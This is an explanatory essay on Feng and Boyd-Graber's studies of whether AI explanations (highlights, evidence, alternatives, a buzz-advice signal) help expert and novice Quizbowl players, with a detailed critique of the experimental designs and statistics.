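# Jordan Boyd-Graber and Shi Feng on Selective Explanations for Human–AI Teams

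## The question, the game and the explanations tested

Jordan Boyd-Graber and Shi Feng are computer scientists who study how people make decisions with help from AI systems, and whether the systems' explanations improve those decisions. Boyd-Graber taught at the University of Maryland until 2026 and is now a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Feng completed a doctorate at Maryland under Boyd-Graber and is now an assistant professor at George Washington University, working on human oversight of AI. George Mason University (2024), announcing a talk by Feng, described this oversight work as an extension of the earlier research on human–AI collaboration.

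A standard machine learning model outputs an answer, perhaps with a confidence score, but no justification. People deciding whether to accept the answer struggle to act on a number alone, and a neural network's confidence is often well above its accuracy. Researchers have therefore built many kinds of explanation. Some highlight the words that mattered most to the answer, while others retrieve similar examples from the training data or list the runner-up answers. Researchers have had more trouble determining which kinds are good.

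Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, proposed judging an explanation by how much it improves people's performance on a real task. Boyd-Graber's lecture slides, *Interpretation*, describe the method as taking a task people already do, showing them a good system's predictions, and measuring how much their performance improves or degrades.

### Usefulness and faithfulness

This standard does not require an explanation to be true of the model, as many researchers want. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning and "plausibility" for how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if engineers train a second model to imitate human-written justifications, its output will sound convincing but need not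 reflect what the first model computed.

Jacovi and Goldberg cite the 2019 study as an example of evaluation by usefulness, and they warn against reading such results as evidence of faithfulness. In their invented example, a system explains its answers with a heat map, which colours the words in the input marked as important. The heat map marks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon find the explanations with content words more convincing, trust those answers more, and perform better. Yet every heat map is false, since the marked words had no special role in the answer. Users improve only because how good the explanation looks correlates with how often the system is right.

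The argument is sound, and Feng and Boyd-Graber had already conceded its main point. They distinguished how well explanations communicate a model's predictions from how faithful they are, and left faithfulness to future work. How much this omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. A quiz player who wants to know when to trust a teammate loses nothing if the heat map is only an indirect signal of correctness (the 2022 study included a direct one, called Autopilot). Faithfulness matters more to a judge who reads a risk score together with its supposed reasons, because the reasons themselves carry legal weight. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

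The two researchers also had no accepted test of faithfulness to run alongside their own. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on proxies, which can disagree. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), validating these proxies remains an open problem for language models too.

Feng and Boyd-Graber's test is what Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call an application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do a real task. To test explanations meant for doctors, for example, researchers have doctors make diagnoses. Two other kinds of evaluation are cheaper. A human-grounded evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. A functionally grounded evaluation uses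 no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy, such as how few features they contain.

Asking people to predict a model's output is the better check on whether they understand the model. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) argues for it on those grounds, since application-grounded tests do not measure faithfulness directly. But a person may be able to predict a model perfectly and still not know when to overrule it. Only an application-grounded test measures the person's decisions. Such tests are slow and expensive, and researchers in natural language processing rarely attempted them, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021).

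### How a question shrank to "did"

Before they tested explanations on people, Feng and Boyd-Graber had found technical reasons to distrust highlights, a popular kind of explanation that marks the words in an input that mattered most to a model's answer. They examined highlights with colleagues in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace et al., 2018), on which Boyd-Graber was senior author.

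To highlight important words, one needs a definition of importance. A common one is the fall in the model's confidence when a word disappears. Write **x** for the input sentence, *y* for the answer the model gives to it, and *f*(*y* | **x**) for the probability the model assigns to that answer. The importance of the word *x*ᵢ is then

*g*(*x*ᵢ | **x**) = *f*(*y* | **x**) − *f*(*y* | **x**₋ᵢ),

where **x**₋ᵢ is the sentence without that word. If confidence drops sharply, the word was important. Computing this exactly takes one run of the model per word, so Feng and colleagues used a faster approximation based on the model's gradient, which picked the same words for removal as the exhaustive calculation.

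Most researchers looked at the words with the highest importance scores. Feng and colleagues instead used input reduction, which repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring word and recomputes the scores for as long as the model's answer stays the same. If the scores measure how important each word is, the remaining words should be the ones most essential to the question.

Input reduction often left nonsense. One test used SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which a model answers questions by selecting a span from a paragraph. The paragraph said that Tesla had spent John Jacob Astor IV's money on the Colorado Springs experiments, and the question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Applying the importance formula to all the deleted words at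 once, including "Tesla", "spend" and "money", gives −0.13, which would mean that together they made the model less confident.

To check whether the leftover words held a clue that a casual reader would miss, the researchers took 200 questions that the model had answered correctly and gave the full versions to one group of crowdworkers and the reduced versions to another. On SQuAD, the first group reached an F1 score of 80.58 and the second 31.72 (F1 measures, out of 100, how far an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer). The model gave the same answers to both versions, because the questions had been shortened in a way that kept its answers unchanged. When other workers compared the reduced questions with versions of the same length made by deleting words at random, they preferred the reduced ones only 53.70% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

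The same thing happened on a visual question-answering task and mostly on SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. People's accuracy fell from 76.40% to 27.66% on pairs where the sentence did follow. It hardly changed on the "neither" pairs, probably because "neither" is a sensible answer when people see only a fragment of text.

Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence. The models had been trained to give high confidence on normal sentences, but not to give low confidence on nonsense. This is a problem for highlights because the importance score is the difference between two confidence values, one of which is measured on a damaged sentence.

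Heat maps can also mislead because words interact in a neural network, whereas the map presents the answer as a weighted sum of separate words. The researchers drew a new heat map after each deletion from a question about a company that won a free advertisement, and the colours changed erratically. "Advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important in one step, after only the lowest-ranked word had been removed.

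Some odd heat maps reflect a fault in the model rather than the method, though. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, "Broncos" had the lowest importance of any word, even though nobody could tell which team was meant without it. A heat map that left "Broncos" unmarked would accurately show that the model was ignoring the key word. Highlights fail when the problem appears only after several deletions, because a single heat map of the full question doesn't show it.

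The authors also tried a repair. They trained the models further on the reduced inputs, rewarding them for being uncertain. In symbols, the training maximised

Σ log *f*(*y* | **x**) + λ Σ ℍ(*f*(*y* | **x̃**)),

where **x̃** stands for a reduced input, ℍ for entropy (a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers), and λ for the weight of the new term. Afterwards the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with confidence at a more modest 0.52. People's F1 on reduced SQuAD questions rose to 51.61, and the model's accuracy on normal questions did not suffer. The repair was real but partial, since people still did far worse on the reduced questions than on the full ones.

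These results come from 2018 models, each built for a single task using LSTMs, an older type of neural network. The figures should not be assumed to hold for current language models without a new test. More generally, the results showed that a highlight can look reasonable to a person and still be a poor guide to how the model will behave. The researchers therefore could not tell from appearance whether highlights would help people, and needed to test them with people doing a task.

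### Quizbowl

They chose Quizbowl as the task, a trivia game that thousands of students play competitively. A moderator or a screen reveals each question word by word, and a player may interrupt, or "buzz", at any point to answer. A correct answer earns ten points. A player who buzzes and answers wrong loses five points and can't answer that question again.

Question writers put the most obscure clues first and the easiest last. An example in *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) opens with the librettist of an opera, who played a character asking for a glass of wine as a dying wish. Several sentences later, it ends by asking for the Mozart opera named after an enchanted woodwind instrument. Anyone who can answer after the first sentence knows a good deal about *The Magic Flute*, while the last requires only a passing acquaintance with Mozart. An earlier correct answer in Quizbowl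 therefore generally means deeper knowledge, but on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* contestants must wait until the host has finished reading, so among those who know the answer, the first to buzz wins.

After each word, a player can buzz or wait. A player with probability *p* of being right can expect 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) points from buzzing, which is positive once *p* exceeds one third. In a match the calculation is harder, because waiting brings easier clues but may also let an opponent buzz first. A player therefore has to keep judging how likely an answer is to be right. A player with an AI teammate must also judge the AI's answers, and explanations are supposed to improve that judgement. In the 2019 experiment the AI, which the researchers call the guesser, updated its answers every four words, and the human alone decided when to buzz and what to say.

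Feng and Boyd-Graber also chose the game because people and computers were good at different parts of it. A computer could memorise every poem and every stock association, such as the link from "phosphonium ylide" to the chemist Wittig. People were better at wordplay and at chained clues like "predecessor of the Queen who pardoned Alan Turing". If one side is better at everything, the team does best by letting that side play, and explanations add little. Current language models can manage both sorts of clue, but *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) compared about 70 AI systems with 155 people on thousands of quiz questions and still found distinct patterns of strength across fields of knowledge.

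Quizbowl's other attraction was its motivated players. Enthusiasts want to win and will learn an unfamiliar interface for practice, while paid crowdworkers may click through an experiment without reading the explanations. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) later listed their criteria for a testbed: a clear standard of success, variety among both participants and questions, and a reason for participants to pay attention to the AI. They wrote that Quizbowl "roughly satisfies" these criteria.

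Quizbowl is a real game with real players, but nobody plays it in tournaments with a computer suggesting answers, so the partnership existed only for the experiment. The stakes are also low, since a wrong buzz loses five points, whereas a doctor's misplaced trust can do much more harm. Feng and Boyd-Graber described their evaluation as task-specific and suggested that the closest practical task is simultaneous translation, where an interpreter also trades accuracy against delay.

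### Alternatives, evidence and highlights

The guesser in the 2019 study was deliberately simple. It compared the words of the question so far with Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions, giving more weight to rarer words, and answered with the label of the best-matching document. Programs of this kind had beaten strong human players. The guesser was linear, meaning that it added up the contributions of individual words, so its explanations could come directly from its own calculation. For a neural network, as the 2018 work had shown, they would have been approximations of uncertain quality. Using a linear guesser made grossly unfaithful explanations unlikely, though it did not establish that the explanations were fully faithful.

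The interface showed the question in the middle of the screen, with the explanations around it. In one example, the text revealed so far described a river whose central basin is "the cuvette", whose navigable part begins at Kisangani, and which receives the Luapula and Lualaba Rivers.

The alternatives, a list of the guesser's top ten answers with their scores, appeared on the left. The Congo River led with 0.1987, ahead of the Zambezi at 0.1121 and the Yukon River at 0.0956. The scores measure how well each document matches the question. They are not probabilities and need not add up to one, so 0.1987 does not mean a 20% chance. The player should look at the gap between first and second place, since a wide gap usually means a confident prediction.

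The evidence appeared below the question, in a panel of the same width so that players could easily compare the two. It consisted of snippets from the stored documents that best matched the question and supported the top answer. In this example, the snippets mentioned the Lualaba and Chambeshi Rivers and a stretch navigable downstream from Kisangani. A player who had never heard of the cuvette could see that the guesser had found a text about a river with the right tributary and port.

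Highlights marked the words that linked the question to the retrieved snippets. The program found the most important words in the snippets, then marked the same words in the question. "Kisangani" and "Lualaba" appear in both texts, and a match on such rare names supports an answer much better than a match on "river". When the evidence panel was off, players saw highlights only in the question.

The 2022 study kept all three explanations but replaced the guesser with one built on BERT, a neural language model. Its highlights came from an attribution method that estimates how much each word influences a neural network's output, so the doubts raised in 2018 apply to them. If highlights failed to help a player in the 2019 experiment, the cause was more likely to be the guesser's answer, the display or the player's use of it than the highlighting method.

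## A randomised experiment on which explanations help

Feng and Boyd-Graber ran their experiment with experts and novices, using 160 new questions. They recruited the experts through a Quizbowl forum and the novices through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The experts competed against each other live, on a site modelled on one that many of them already used for practice. The novices played alone with the guesser, because the researchers thought the game was hard enough for them without opponents.

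For each question, the program randomly switched the alternatives, the evidence and the highlights on or off, giving eight possible configurations, including one with all three off. The guesser showed everyone the same answers, but two experts in the same match could see different explanations of them. Each player saw many configurations, so the researchers could compare the same player's results with and without an explanation. This matters because players differ so much in what they know.

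By pure chance, a player might have seen one configuration far more often than another. To balance the counts, the program gave configuration *C* a weight of *N* − #(*C*, *P*) in the draw for player *P*. #(*C*, *P*) is the number of times the player had already seen *C*, and *N* is the number of questions divided by eight, or 20 for the full set. If a player had seen evidence alone five times and highlights alone ten times, the weights would be 15 and 10, so evidence alone would be one and a half times as likely as highlights alone to come next.

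Novices usually stopped after the 20 questions required of them. Many experts kept playing, and seven answered all 160. After removing players who had answered very few questions, the researchers had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices.

The researchers chose a linear guesser over a neural one because of its explanations, and they lost little accuracy by doing so. When Rodriguez and colleagues compared guessers on complete questions, a retrieval system of this kind answered 54.5% correctly, while the best of several neural networks answered about 51%. BERT was better on first sentences, but only by 9.3% to 6.2%. If the retrieval system had been much weaker, players would have had good reason to ignore it, however good its explanations were.

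### Separating the explanation from the player

A correct answer may come from the player's knowledge, an easy question or a helpful explanation. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) kept prior knowledge out of their experiment by inventing aliens with their own food preferences and medicines. Participants checked whether a recommendation followed from its explanation. Feng and Boyd-Graber wanted prior knowledge in the game, since a player with an AI teammate has to weigh what they know against the AI's answer. But they followed Narayanan and colleagues in using a regression to separate these influences on a correct answer.

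Theirs was a logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* that an answer is right. In outline,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + player + question + configuration + *c* × buzz position.

Each player, each question and each of the eight configurations has its own weight. Buzz position is the fraction of the question revealed when the player buzzed, and *c* is its weight. For experts, the model also included the number of active players and the accuracy of the current leader. A positive weight raises the odds of a correct answer. A weight of 0.5, for example, would raise a player's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 62%, or from 90% to 94%.

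The researchers also wanted to know whether explanations work better together than separately. For highlights (*H*) and evidence (*E*), the additional effect of showing both is

*w*(*H* and *E*) − *w*(*H*) − *w*(*E*),

where *w* is a configuration's weight, measured from the configuration with everything off. Suppose highlights had a weight of 0.3 and evidence 0.2. If both together had a weight of 0.7, the extra 0.2 would be a "combo gain". If both together had only 0.4, the missing 0.1 would be a "combo loss", which might happen if players ran out of time to read everything.

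### Highlights for experts, evidence for novices

Experts' accuracy improved most with highlights, and novices' improved most with evidence. Experts also gained from combining the two, while novices did not. Snippets are easier to compare with the question when they contain highlights. Experts had a higher baseline, and the explanations changed their results less.

Feng and Boyd-Graber suggested that highlights suit a fast game because they sit in the text the player is already reading. To use the evidence, a player has to look away from the question, and they thought experienced players would know when they had time to. That may explain why experts gained from the combination. It doesn't explain why evidence was the best single explanation for novices, who presumably know less about when to look away. Perhaps novices had more to learn from it, since a snippet about the tributaries of the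 Congo is of little use to someone who can already name them.

The difference in combo gains is based on little data. The 600 novice answers were spread over eight configurations, or about 75 each, and estimating a combo gain means comparing four of them (both explanations, each one alone, and neither). If about half the answers were right, the standard error of a combo gain, its typical error due to chance, would be roughly 12 percentage points for novices and 6 for experts. Novices could have had a combo gain of ten points without the experiment detecting it. The results for single explanations are more precise, with standard errors of about 4 points for novices and 2 for experts, because each explanation was shown for about half of all answers.

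The two groups differed in more than skill. The experts were enthusiasts playing against rivals, while the others were paid workers playing alone, and the average expert answered more than three times as many questions. Randomisation makes the comparison of explanations fair within each group, but it can't show that expertise caused the difference between the groups.

It is still plausible that different people need different explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, a 2025 study, text explanations most often misled people without AI experience into accepting a wrong suggestion (73.3%), while bar charts most often misled people with experience (59.0%).

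### Buzzing too early

In Quizbowl, a player who answers sooner with the same accuracy has improved. Highlights sped up buzzing the most for both experts and novices. With explanations, both groups gave more correct answers early. Experts did not become significantly more aggressive overall, but novices did, and they buzzed too readily near the start of questions, when the guesser was least reliable. A similar retrieval system tested by Rodriguez and colleagues was right only about one time in sixteen when given just the first sentence of a question.

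Novices buzzed at about the same point as experts but were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber took this as a sign that novices trusted the guesser too much, while experts "mentally tune out bad suggestions". They concluded that an explanation must convey whether to trust the AI's answer as well as what the answer is.

Novices' early buzzing can reasonably be read as excessive trust in the AI, but they might also have been overconfident in their own knowledge or wanted to get through twenty paid questions quickly. Stronger evidence of excessive trust is that novices buzzed earlier when they saw explanations, because the program assigned those explanations at random. But an earlier buzz doesn't show that the player then gave the AI's wrong answer. Measuring over-reliance properly requires counting such answers, as later experiments with wrong language-model explanations did.

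Researchers have since found a similar pattern outside trivia. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, novices followed the AI more than experienced tutors did. As a result, the novices were more accurate overall but also more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, while the experienced tutors sometimes dismissed good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes the same split in the wider literature, including experienced radiologists who ignore correct advice that contradicts their first diagnosis.

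The tutoring result suggests that the novices in Quizbowl may have improved just by following the AI more often. If an AI is usually right, following it more often raises people's accuracy even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. This happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where more detailed advice with explanations raised appropriate reliance (accepting correct advice or overriding incorrect advice) from 61.8% to 66.9% of decisions. The improvement came from accepting more correct advice, with no detectable increase in overriding incorrect advice. The accuracy figures from the 2019 experiment can't rule out the same explanation for its novices' gains.

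### Thoreau and Copernicus

The explanations worked on one question whose answer was Henry David Thoreau's essay "Civil Disobedience". The text revealed so far said that its author had refused to pay a poll tax to support the Mexican-American War, and that its ideas had inspired Martin Luther King and Gandhi. The evidence was a passage about Thoreau refusing to pay the tax because he opposed the war and slavery, with "refused", "poll tax" and the name of the war highlighted in both texts. Eight of the twelve experts who answered the question were right. Three experts who had the evidence answered correctly before the halfway point, while the earliest correct answer without it came after 72% of the question had been revealed.

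A player could check this evidence quickly, because the passage contained the same story as the question in nearly the same words. But the passage also included Thoreau's name, which may have been nearly all the three experts needed.

In the other example, the explanation failed to convince. The question was about a man whose book first appeared with a preface by Andreas Osiander titled "Ad Lectorem". The guesser correctly proposed Copernicus, and the evidence included the statement that the "Ad Lectorem" preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". Three experts who saw this rejected Copernicus and gave other answers before the halfway point.

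Osiander, not Copernicus, wrote the preface, so the evidence in fact supported the answer. Feng and Boyd-Graber blamed the different wording and the confusing "not". The highlights marked "Ad Lectorem", "preface" and "book", which showed players that the two texts shared a subject, but players had to work out for themselves that the texts agreed. A player reading quickly could easily take the sentence as a denial. The researchers suggested that marking separate words may not be enough.

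This was under-reliance, which may be the more common error among experts. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a later study of Quizbowl teams, reported rates of 3.9% for missed opportunities and 1.7% for being misled. Rejecting good answers also does more harm as the AI improves. In *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, Carroll (2026) places a May 2019 quiz match in the last days when people could beat such machines.

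### The explanation or the answer?

The most serious problem with the experiment is its baseline, which hid the AI's answer along with all three explanations. Turning on the alternatives showed that answer at the top of a list, and turning on the evidence showed it in the panel's heading ("for Congo River", in the interface example). So if players did better with evidence than with nothing, they may have used the evidence to judge the answer, or they may just have read the answer and typed it in.

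Still, the AI's answer alone can't easily explain the ranking, because the list of alternatives also included that answer and novices gained more from the evidence. Something in the evidence snippets must have helped them, unless they overlooked the list or found its ten names distracting.

The experts' result raises a different problem. Highlights alone marked words in the question without naming an answer, so players could not have used them to decide whether to accept one. The highlights may have drawn attention to the most useful clue, or suggested that the guesser had found a good match. Either would help players, but not by helping them judge an AI's answer.

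The missing comparison is a condition that shows the AI's answer without an explanation. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) included one in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They gave 300 Mechanical Turk workers either no AI help, a prediction alone, or a prediction with a rule explaining it. Some workers used census data to judge whether a person had a high income. Seeing the AI's prediction made them more accurate, but adding the explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy further. Others judged whether a defendant would reoffend, and neither kind of help made a significant difference to their accuracy.

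Those workers were laypeople making two-way choices, and explanations can help more in other settings. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave domain experts either predictions alone or predictions with heat maps. In a manufacturing task, the heat maps cut the median error rate fivefold. So the explanations could have produced the gains in Quizbowl, but the 2019 design can't show how much they contributed. In their 2022 study, Feng and Boyd-Graber always displayed the guesser's answer to better isolate the effect of the explanations.

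### Controlling for the buzz

A separate flaw is that the regression controls for buzz position, which the explanations change. Controlling for something the treatment affects can undo the benefit of randomisation, as Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. A player's skill is safe to control for because it is fixed before the question begins.

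Suppose half the players know the answer early. With or without highlights, they buzz when 40% of the question has appeared and are right 90% of the time. The other half are right 70% of the time, with or without highlights, but they buzz at 80% without highlights and at 40% with them. Highlights make these players faster without making them less accurate. Yet among buzzes at the 40% mark, accuracy falls from 90% without highlights to 80% with them, because the less knowledgeable players now buzz there too. Comparing buzzes at the same position would therefore make the highlights look harmful.

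With other numbers, the error could be in the opposite direction. Montgomery and colleagues show that such bias can have any size and either direction, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that these comparisons generally have no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves the controlled variable unchanged. The regression's player weights don't solve the problem because they capture a player's general ability, not whether the player knows this particular answer.

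Feng and Boyd-Graber knew that explanations affected buzzing and analysed buzz position separately as an outcome, but they also left buzz position in the accuracy model. This mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues found that 46.7% of 75 experimental articles in leading political science journals controlled for, or selected data by, something the treatment could have changed.

The researchers also compared accuracy with each explanation on and off, without the regression. Evidence significantly improved novices' accuracy in this comparison too, so that finding doesn't depend on the flawed control. The gains from combining explanations come from the regression, so they deserve less confidence.

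### Attention and layout

Feng and Boyd-Graber also acknowledged that they had not measured what players looked at, so if someone improved with evidence on the screen, they couldn't tell how much that person had used it. They wrote that they could not derive causality from correlation. This is slightly too cautious, because the program assigned explanations at random. A comparison without the buzz-position control can therefore show that displaying an explanation changed results, but not that reading it did. They proposed using an eye tracker to find out.

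The layout may have influenced the ranking as well. Each explanation had a fixed place on the screen, so some probably got more attention. Putting them all in one place would be fairer but less practical, since highlights belong in the question and evidence is easiest to use beside it. The display also changed from one question to the next, which may have confused players who had seen only a short tutorial. The researchers suggested adding warm-up questions and keeping the same layout for several questions in a row. They also tested only one method of producing each kind of explanation, so a poor result for the list of alternatives, for example, might be due to how that list was produced.

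Eye tracking might also show when an explanation is worth displaying. For instance, if highlights helped only when the guesser's top two answers had similar scores, the interface could hide the highlights at other times to give players less to read. Feng and Boyd-Graber proposed automating such adjustments with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns from a reward, in this case the player's performance. The program could change the font sizes or how it chose highlights, or add buttons for agreeing and disagreeing with the AI.

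## A trial of explanations chosen for each player and question

The 2019 results suggested that experts and novices need different explanations. A guesser is also more reliable on some questions than on others. For their 2022 study, Feng and Boyd-Graber therefore built a selector, a program that chooses which explanations a player sees on each question and learns from that player's results.

### Twenty configurations

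Unlike in 2019, the AI's answer stayed on the screen whichever explanations the selector chose. The selector could turn highlights on or off separately in the question and the evidence. It couldn't highlight hidden evidence, and the researchers allowed five combinations of evidence and highlights. The selector could also turn Autopilot and the list of alternatives on or off, and that list now had five answers instead of ten. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 configurations. The selector picked one configuration at the start of each question and kept it to the end, but the content, including which words were highlighted, changed as new clues appeared.

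Autopilot, which was new, coloured the guesser's answer red to advise buzzing and grey to advise waiting. It normalised the scores of the top five answers and advised buzzing if the first two differed by more than 0.05. For example, it would advise buzzing with scores of 0.31 and 0.24, but waiting with 0.27 and 0.24.

A player who obeyed Autopilot and always gave the guesser's answer would score exactly what the AI would score alone. If the other explanations helped only by indicating when the guesser was probably right, Autopilot's one-bit signal should help just as much.

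### Expected wins

Feng and Boyd-Graber had the selector maximise expected wins (EW), a single score that rewards both accuracy and speed. Rodriguez and colleagues had devised it to estimate the chance of beating an average human player. An early correct answer is worth more because fewer opponents would have answered correctly before then. With weights estimated from records of earlier games, EW gives a correct answer 0.3 halfway through the question and 0.05 at the end.

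As both papers describe it, EW deducts nothing for a wrong answer, although the game deducts five points. A player who buzzes wrongly still loses the chance to answer that question again, but this penalty can be too small. Suppose a player halfway through a question has a one-in-four chance of being right, and would be certain of the answer by the end. Buzzing now is worth 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 EW on average, more than the 0.05 from waiting. In game points, the same buzz loses 1.25 on average, so never answering would be better.

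A selector trained on EW might therefore favour explanations that encourage rash buzzing, which was the novices' weakness in 2019. The experts at least had a reason to hold back, because they were playing a real game against rivals. QANTA 2026, a more recent contest for quiz-playing AI systems, uses measures that address this risk. It judges systems on such questions by expected score, average buzz position and buzz precision, according to *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026).

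### Learning what to show

To choose a configuration, the selector relied on a user model, which predicts the EW that a particular player will earn on a particular question with a particular configuration. The model's inputs included:

- the text of the question, as represented by BERT;
- the guesser's confidence in its top answers, the gap between them, and whether their scores and ranks had changed;
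- the player's accuracy, usual buzzing position and average EW so far, and how far that EW fell short of an ideal buzzer's;
- the share of words highlighted in the question and the evidence, and the longest highlighted stretch in each.

According to the preprint of the study, Feng and Boyd-Graber did not retrain the user model during play. As a player answered more questions, the record fed into the model changed, and so did the selector's estimates. In *Evaluating AI*, the slides for a job talk, Feng (2023) showed the selector training offline before it learned from live players, and listed this "warm start" among the project's lessons. Without it, the selector could have tried each of the 20 configurations only three times, because a crowdworker answered 60 questions.

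The selector also had to balance trying different configurations against using the one with the best record. It received a player's result only for the configuration it displayed, so if it always used the one with the best record, it could keep showing one that had done well early by chance and never find a better one. Constant experimentation, however, would keep giving players poor displays. This is called a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

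Feng and Boyd-Graber name their solution, an algorithm called LinUCB, without printing its rule. The standard version comes from Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, who used it to pick news stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page. It chooses the option *a* with the largest value of

**θ̂**ₐᵀ**x** + α √(**x**ᵀ**A**ₐ⁻¹**x**).

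The first term is the predicted reward, where **x** is the list of features describing the situation and **θ̂**ₐ holds the weights learned for option *a*. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix **A**ₐ starts as the identity matrix and grows each time the program tries option *a*, which shrinks the bonus in similar situations. The constant α sets how much the program experiments.

An invented example shows how the selector can choose a configuration it has tried less often. Suppose there is a single feature that always equals 1, and α is 0.4. Then **A**ₐ is one plus the number of times the selector has shown that configuration.

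| Configuration | Times shown | Predicted EW | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights only | 15 | 0.25 | 0.4 / √16 = 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Evidence only | 3 | 0.20 | 0.4 / √4 = 0.20 | 0.40 |

The selector shows the evidence, even though highlights have done better so far. If the player then scores nothing, the predicted EW for evidence falls to 0.16 and its bonus to 0.18, for a total of 0.34, and the selector goes back to highlights.

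### Two experiments, six conditions

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 20 crowdworkers through Mechanical Turk. After trying out the interface freely, each person played alone on the same 60 questions in a different random order. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the selector or to one of the other conditions.

The second was a live tournament for 20 experts from trivia forums, with 144 newly written questions in six rounds of 24. The experts played in three rooms, sorted at first by self-reported skill. After each round, the top 20% of players in a room moved up and the bottom 20% moved down, which kept the games competitive.

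| Condition | What the player saw besides the AI's answer | Used with |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Crowdworkers |
| Everything | All the explanations | Both groups |
| Autopilot | Only the advice to buzz or wait | Both groups |
| Random | A new random configuration for each question | Both groups |
| Selective | The selector's choice for each question | Both groups |
| AI-only | No human player; Autopilot decided when to buzz | Both groups |

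In both experiments, Selective had the highest cumulative EW of all the conditions with a human player. Among experts, it beat both Everything and the AI playing alone. Among crowdworkers, it roughly matched the AI alone and was only slightly better than Everything.

For the crowdworkers, the comparison with None is more informative. People who saw the AI's answer without any explanation scored far below the AI alone, even though they could have copied every answer. Evidently they didn't know when to trust it. Explanations closed most of that gap, and this time they couldn't have done so by revealing the answer, since people in None saw it too. Autopilot may account for some of the improvement, though, because it was part of the full display and the selector could also use it.

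Matching the AI's score is a modest achievement for a team, because the AI could have done that alone. The experts' result is more impressive because their teams beat the AI, so the experts must have contributed knowledge or better timing. But neither experiment had people play without seeing the AI's answer, and the guesser was only about as accurate as the experts, so these results don't show whether the experts would have done just as well by themselves.

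In the Autopilot condition, both groups scored below the AI alone, which means they often departed from its advice and did worse as a result. Feng and Boyd-Graber read this as a sign of synergy in the other conditions, where people could better judge when to follow the AI and when to use their own knowledge. That reading is possible, but players who ignored a red or grey signal may have treated a panel of evidence quite differently.

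### What the selector learned

The experts' selectors learned to leave out some explanations. At first they favoured the alternatives, perhaps because a list of answers is the easiest explanation to understand. After about 60 questions, they settled on showing question highlights most often, then evidence, then alternatives, the same order the researchers reported from 2019.

This agreement is encouraging because the two studies used different guessers and different methods. It also shows how slowly the selector learned. The crowdworkers' whole session was sixty questions, so their selectors may have had little time to use what they had learned, which could be one reason selection helped the crowdworkers so little.

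Feng and Boyd-Graber also noted that the gap between Selective and Everything grew as players answered more questions, and they linked this to the selector having more data on each player. However, the scores are cumulative, so a constant advantage per question would widen the gap even without any learning. If Selective earned 0.05 EW more per question than Everything, its lead would be 1 EW after 20 questions and 7.2 EW after 144. Evidence of learning would have to come from a lead that grew faster and faster, or from a comparison of early and late questions.

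### Small groups and missing comparisons

Twenty crowdworkers were divided among five conditions and twenty experts among four, which would put four crowdworkers or five experts in each condition if the groups were equal. Feng and Boyd-Graber report neither the group sizes nor any significance tests, although they state in the abstract that selective explanations improve performance for both crowdworkers and experts.

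Group size matters more here than in 2019 because this trial compared different people rather than the same player under different configurations. One unusually strong expert in a group of five could raise the group's average enough to put it ahead. The long tournament doesn't solve this problem, because asking 144 questions measures each player more precisely but doesn't add players.

The trial also left out the None condition for experts. The researchers had advertised an interface with explanations and didn't want to disappoint volunteers who were playing for fun. They argued that the omission should not matter because the 2019 study had already compared that baseline with other conditions. But the 2019 baseline hid the AI's answer, while None displayed it, so it remained untested whether explanations help experts who can already see the answer.

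The trial also left out most fixed configurations, such as highlights and evidence for everyone on every question, to keep the number of groups down. This limits what it can show about personalisation. The Everything condition used the strongest fixed display the researchers knew of from 2019, but the selector came to choose a smaller one more often. That smaller display might have worked as well as the selector if all players had received it. The Random condition shows that varying the display was not enough, but it can't distinguish choosing well for each person from finding one uncluttered layout that suits most people.

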